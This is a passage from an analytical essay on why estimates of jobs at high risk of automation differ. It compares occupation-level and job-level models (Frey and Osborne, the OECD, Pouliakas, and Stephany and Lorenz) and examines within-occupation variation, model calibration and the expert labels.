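The 2021 paper also separates automation risk from exposure to AI. Pouliakas measured exposure with an index by Webb (2020), which is based on how closely the wording of AI patents overlaps with descriptions of an occupation's tasks. Creative thinking was associated with lower automation risk but higher exposure to AI. Pouliakas takes this as a sign that AI may make skilled workers more productive instead of replacing them. The index can't distinguish between these outcomes, since a patent for software that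 drafts designs would raise a designer's exposure whether the software helped the designer or replaced them.

He has kept to this view as AI has spread. Milikic's *AI literacy at work* (updated February 2026) quotes him as saying that AI use is "more about redefining jobs rather than replacing them". He was presenting Cedefop's AI skills survey, in which about one in three European workers used AI tools at work, but only about 15% had received any training in AI. In November 2026 he spoke at a conference about how radically AI is changing the tasks people do at work. According to emakedonia.gr's *Ημερίδα για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), he said AI speeds work up but quality still requires critical thinking and training.

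The survey is better evidence for the lack of training than for the claim about replacement. Cedefop carried it out in 2024 (Καρδαμπίκης, 2026, *Πόσοι έτοιμοι είναι οι Ευρωπαίοι εργαζόμενοι*), and AI systems have become far more capable since then. Cedefop also asked workers about the jobs they had, so their answers can show how AI is changing those jobs but not how many other people have lost theirs.

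## Why the job-level estimates are lower

Economists who make job-level estimates usually attribute the gap to differences between jobs in the same occupation. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn tested this explanation a year after their OECD paper.

### The fall from 38% to 9%

In *Revisiting the Risk of Automation* (2017), Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage applied their model to US workers in two ways. They first gave everyone in an occupation the same tasks, using the occupation's median for each task, and estimated that 38% of workers were at high risk of automation. When they used each worker's own tasks instead, the estimate was 9%.

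Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2019), in *Digitalization and the Future of Work*, treat these results as a breakdown of the whole gap. They attribute the drop from 47% to 38% to data and method, and the drop from 38% to 9% to differences between jobs within occupations, which would then account for 29 of the gap's 38 percentage points.

The drop from 38% to 9% is surprisingly large. If the middle worker in an occupation has a risk above 70%, at least half of its workers do. So if the median tasks described the middle worker, at least 19% of US workers, half of the 38%, should have stayed at high risk. The median tasks must often describe a job that is easier to automate than most real jobs in the occupation.

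This can happen because the median is taken separately for each task. Suppose a shop has three assistants. One trains colleagues, one gives presentations and one programs the website. Only one assistant does each task, so the median for each is zero. The composite assistant does none of the tasks and has a higher risk than any of the real ones. Arnold, Arntz and colleagues (2018) suggest something similar in *No need for automation angst but automation policies*, writing that workers specialise in different "non-automatable niches".

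This is a good objection to describing an occupation by its medians, but Frey and Osborne did not use medians. Their experts read task lists, which can include training, presenting and programming even if no single worker does all three. The 38% figure is therefore a poor substitute for an occupation-based estimate like theirs.

### How much jobs in the same occupation differ

Falck, Guo and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence on the variation itself in *Training, Automation, and Wages*. To study whether training protects workers from automation, they calculated a risk for each worker. They applied the weights that Nedelkoska and Quintini had estimated from Canadian workers to the PIAAC answers of more than 90,000 workers in 37 countries.

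The average risk of automation was 46%. Workers' risk typically differed from their occupation's average by about 17 percentage points (a standard deviation of 0.167). Food preparation assistants had the highest average risk, at 61%, but one in twenty of them had a risk no higher than the average for production and service managers, the occupation with the lowest average risk.

These figures are for broad two-digit occupations, which group waiters with hairdressers. In countries with four-digit codes, Falck and colleagues found almost the same standard deviation within the detailed occupations, 0.169. The variation therefore does not come from the breadth of the two-digit groups.

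But the similarity is also a reason to doubt the measure. If waiters and hairdressers differ as much as Frey and Osborne's model implies, separating such occupations should leave much less variation within each group. Coelli and Borland argue that PIAAC's broad occupations and limited set of tasks hide such differences, and that this explains most of the gap between the 47% and 9% estimates. The four-digit result is consistent with their criticism of the limited set of tasks.

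Some of the variation must also come from errors in people's answers. In Germany, interviewers returned to the same people about three and a half years later. Workers whose risk had been high for their occupation tended to have moved closer to its average, which Falck and colleagues interpret as jobs becoming more alike. Random errors would produce the same pattern, since someone who happens to understate how often they give advice is unlikely to understate it by as much the next time. But errors can't explain all of the variation, because workers with a lower risk earn more than others in the same occupation, industry and country.

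Osborne and Frey doubt that truck drivers' tasks vary much, and expect all the drivers to be exposed when autonomous vehicles arrive. PIAAC is badly suited to testing this because it has no questions about driving. A driver who often trains new colleagues gets a lower predicted risk than one who never does, although a self-driving truck could take over the driving from both.

Even real differences may not protect jobs if employers simplify the work so that machines can do it, as Osborne and Frey expect. A haulage firm could assign all the training to one person and automate the other drivers' work. But this doesn't always happen. Arntz and colleagues cite American bank tellers, whose numbers rose as cash machines spread. The machines took over some tasks, and the tellers became more valuable in others, such as dealing with small business customers.

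### Why variation can't explain the whole gap

Seven years after the 2013 paper, Frey told the New Statesman that the OECD had not published "a single plot or figure" showing that variation explained the gap. Simple arithmetic suggests that variation could not have explained it.

If the 60 workers in an occupation have an average risk of 95%, at most ten of them, or one in six, can be at or below 70%. With ten workers at 70% and the other 50 at 100%, the average is exactly 95%, and moving an eleventh worker down to 70% would bring it below that. For cashiers, whose probability in Frey and Osborne's model was 97%, the limit is one in ten.

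The same calculation can be done for the whole American workforce, because Coelli and Borland list the share of employees above a series of risk thresholds. They put 48% of employees, excluding the self-employed, in occupations with an automation risk above 70%. If jobs within each of these occupations varied in the way that takes the most workers out of the high-risk group, while the occupation's average stayed at Frey and Osborne's estimate, at least 29% of all employees would still be at high risk. The job-level estimates for the United States are 9% and 10%.

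So the averages must have fallen as well. The results of Falck and colleagues confirm this for the weights used by Nedelkoska and Quintini. With all countries pooled, no two-digit occupation has an average risk above 61%. If everyone had the average risk of their occupation, nobody would be above the high-risk threshold. In this model, variation between jobs within an occupation therefore raises the high-risk share instead of lowering it.

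### Sharp and weak predictions

A model can also lower the estimated share of jobs at high risk simply because it predicts the labels less well. If machines could do 50 of 100 jobs, a model with good information might put half of the jobs at 95% and half at 5%, while a model with less useful information might put half at 65% and half at 35%. Both sets of probabilities can be correct on average, and both add up to 50 automatable jobs, but the high-risk share is 50% in the first model and zero in the second.

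The published results look much like this. The gap is far smaller at a threshold of 50% than at 70%:

| | Above 70% | Above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne (US employees) | 48% | 64% |
| Nedelkoska and Quintini (32 countries) | 14% | 46% |
| Pouliakas (EU employees) | 14% | 54% |

These figures are only roughly comparable because they come from different countries. Arntz and colleagues' estimate fits the pattern less well, because the median American worker in their study had a risk of only 35%.

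In Pouliakas's main model, 74% of employees have a risk between 30% and 70%. This is what one would expect if the answers about skills did little to separate jobs labelled 1 from jobs labelled 0. If the surveys gave better information about individual jobs, the predicted risks should spread out, and an occupation at 60% would split into jobs machines can almost certainly do and jobs they almost certainly can't.

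The difference may also be partly due to Frey and Osborne's model, whose probabilities could be too close to 0 or 1. They estimated the effects of nine variables from only 70 occupations, and a model can easily overfit so few cases. Coelli and Borland think the two peaks in the distribution are probably an artefact of the type of model and the nearly even split between labels of 1 and 0.

The expert labels are the only data on automatability that either Osborne and Frey or the OECD authors had, so Osborne and Frey argue for judging the models by how well they predict labels left out of training. They report that their non-linear model has a clearly higher AUC, which measures how well a model ranks occupations, than the OECD's linear model.

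That is a good reason to prefer their ranking of occupations, but the AUC depends only on the ranking. Halving every probability would leave the AUC unchanged but put no job above 70%. To decide between 47% and 14%, one needs to know whether about 90% of the occupations given a probability of 0.9 have a label of 1. Frey and Osborne also compared their own models by log-likelihood, which penalises misplaced confidence, but the AUC was the only measure they could use to compare their results with the OECD's.

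A linear model can also give a high figure. Coelli and Borland fitted an ordinary logistic regression to the same 70 labels and nine O\*NET variables and got a high-risk share of 54%. Pouliakas, like Nedelkoska and Quintini, also used logistic regression, but with workers' own answers instead of O\*NET's scores.

### The Austrian experiment

Stephany and Lorenz (2021), in *The Future of Employment Revisited*, attribute the lower estimates to the form of the labels instead. In the winter of 2017–18 they asked 35 experts in Austria, some from machine learning and some from industry, whether machines would take over the characteristic tasks of about 100 common occupations "to a significant degree" within ten years. They then fitted two kinds of model to PIAAC data on German workers and used them to predict the automation risks of Austrian workers.

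The yes-or-no model used only the 45 occupations on which at least 75% of the experts agreed. The fractional model used the share of experts who said yes, so shop sales assistants counted as 0.42. The yes-or-no model produced a distribution with two peaks and put 45% of Austrian jobs at high risk, while the fractional model produced a bell-shaped distribution and put 12% at high risk. Both models used individual workers' tasks, so variation within occupations could not explain the difference. Stephany and Lorenz concluded that the gap between the published estimates came mainly from the choice of model.

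In *The future of employment revisited*, Lorenz, Stephany and Kluge (2023) later gave more weight to variation. They reran the fractional model with each occupation's median tasks and changed how much the experts had to agree for a yes-or-no label.

| Labels | Tasks | High-risk jobs in Austria |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, at least 90% agreement | Individual | 57% |
| Yes or no, at least 75% agreement | Individual | 45% |
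| Yes or no, at least 50% agreement | Individual | 24% |
| Share of experts who said yes | Occupation medians | 20% |
| Share of experts who said yes | Individual | 12% |

Using individual tasks instead of medians lowers the share by eight points, so variation seems to matter, although medians can also mislead here. The required level of agreement matters much more. Lowering it to 50% includes the disputed occupations again and cuts the yes-or-no model's share by almost half, so much of the 45% comes from leaving those occupations out.

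Lorenz and colleagues consider the lower shares more plausible because the fractional model's predictions correlated more strongly with data not used to fit it, at 0.68 against just over 0.6. This comparison isn't fair, because the models predicted different things for different sets of occupations.

Their account fits the 9% estimate well, because Arntz and colleagues started from probabilities and used a fractional model, but it doesn't fit Pouliakas's estimate of 14%. He used yes-or-no labels, and the Oxford experts had chosen occupations they felt confident about, much as the Austrian model kept only those on which most experts agreed. Weak prediction can explain his low estimate, because a model trained on clear labels still gives middling probabilities if the survey answers don't predict those labels well.

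Pouliakas did not test whether his estimate is lower because jobs within an occupation really differ or because his model predicts poorly. He could have given all employees in an occupation its average skills, run the same model again and counted how many had an automation risk above 70%. If the share had risen from 14% to nearly 47%, within-occupation variation would be a convincing explanation. If it had stayed near 14%, the cause would lie in the model or the survey. Arntz and colleagues nevertheless cite his 14% as confirmation that data and method do not explain the gap. His result shows that a low figure does not depend on PIAAC, but a model using another survey's data can also predict the labels badly.

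### Are the expert labels right?

All four estimates use the same labels from the 2013 workshop, so the two estimates of 14% could agree even if the labels were wrong.

Coelli and Borland found that employment growth from 2013 to 2018 was 6.6 percentage points lower in an occupation with an automation probability of 1 than in one with a probability of 0. Accounting for routine and manual work reduced the difference to 2.7 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Employment in high-risk occupations still grew by about 7%, compared with 11% in the rest. Employment of personal care aides, a high-risk occupation in Frey and Osborne's model, rose from 1.14 million to over 2 million.

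Slow adoption could explain these figures even if the labels are right, but Coelli and Borland found a more specific problem with physical work. They found no relation between the labels and the three variables for perception and manipulation, and the model's probabilities of automation were higher in occupations that scored higher on these supposed bottlenecks.

Yet employment grew about six points more slowly in the third of jobs that needed the least perception and manipulation than in the middle third. This suggests that the experts may have underrated physical work as a barrier to automation. The evidence is mixed, though, because employment grew no faster in the jobs that needed the most perception and manipulation than in the middle third.

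The Austrian survey offers a partial check on the Oxford labels. Its question was different, requiring machines to take over only a significant part of the work, but within ten years. About 90% of the experts said yes for cashiers and 76% for car, taxi and van drivers, in line with the Oxford labels. They were split on accountants, with 63% saying yes. Only 18% said yes for waiters, which supports the Oxford experts against Frey and Osborne's model.

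The experts also gave these answers before chatbots could write code or articles on request. Only 36% of them said yes for software developers and 27% for journalists.

More capable machines would raise the job-level estimates much more than Frey and Osborne's. If new labels raised everyone's odds enough to turn a risk of 50% into 70%, Frey and Osborne's high-risk share would rise from 48% to 64% of US employees. Pouliakas's would rise from 14% to 54% of EU employees, because so many of them are just below the threshold.
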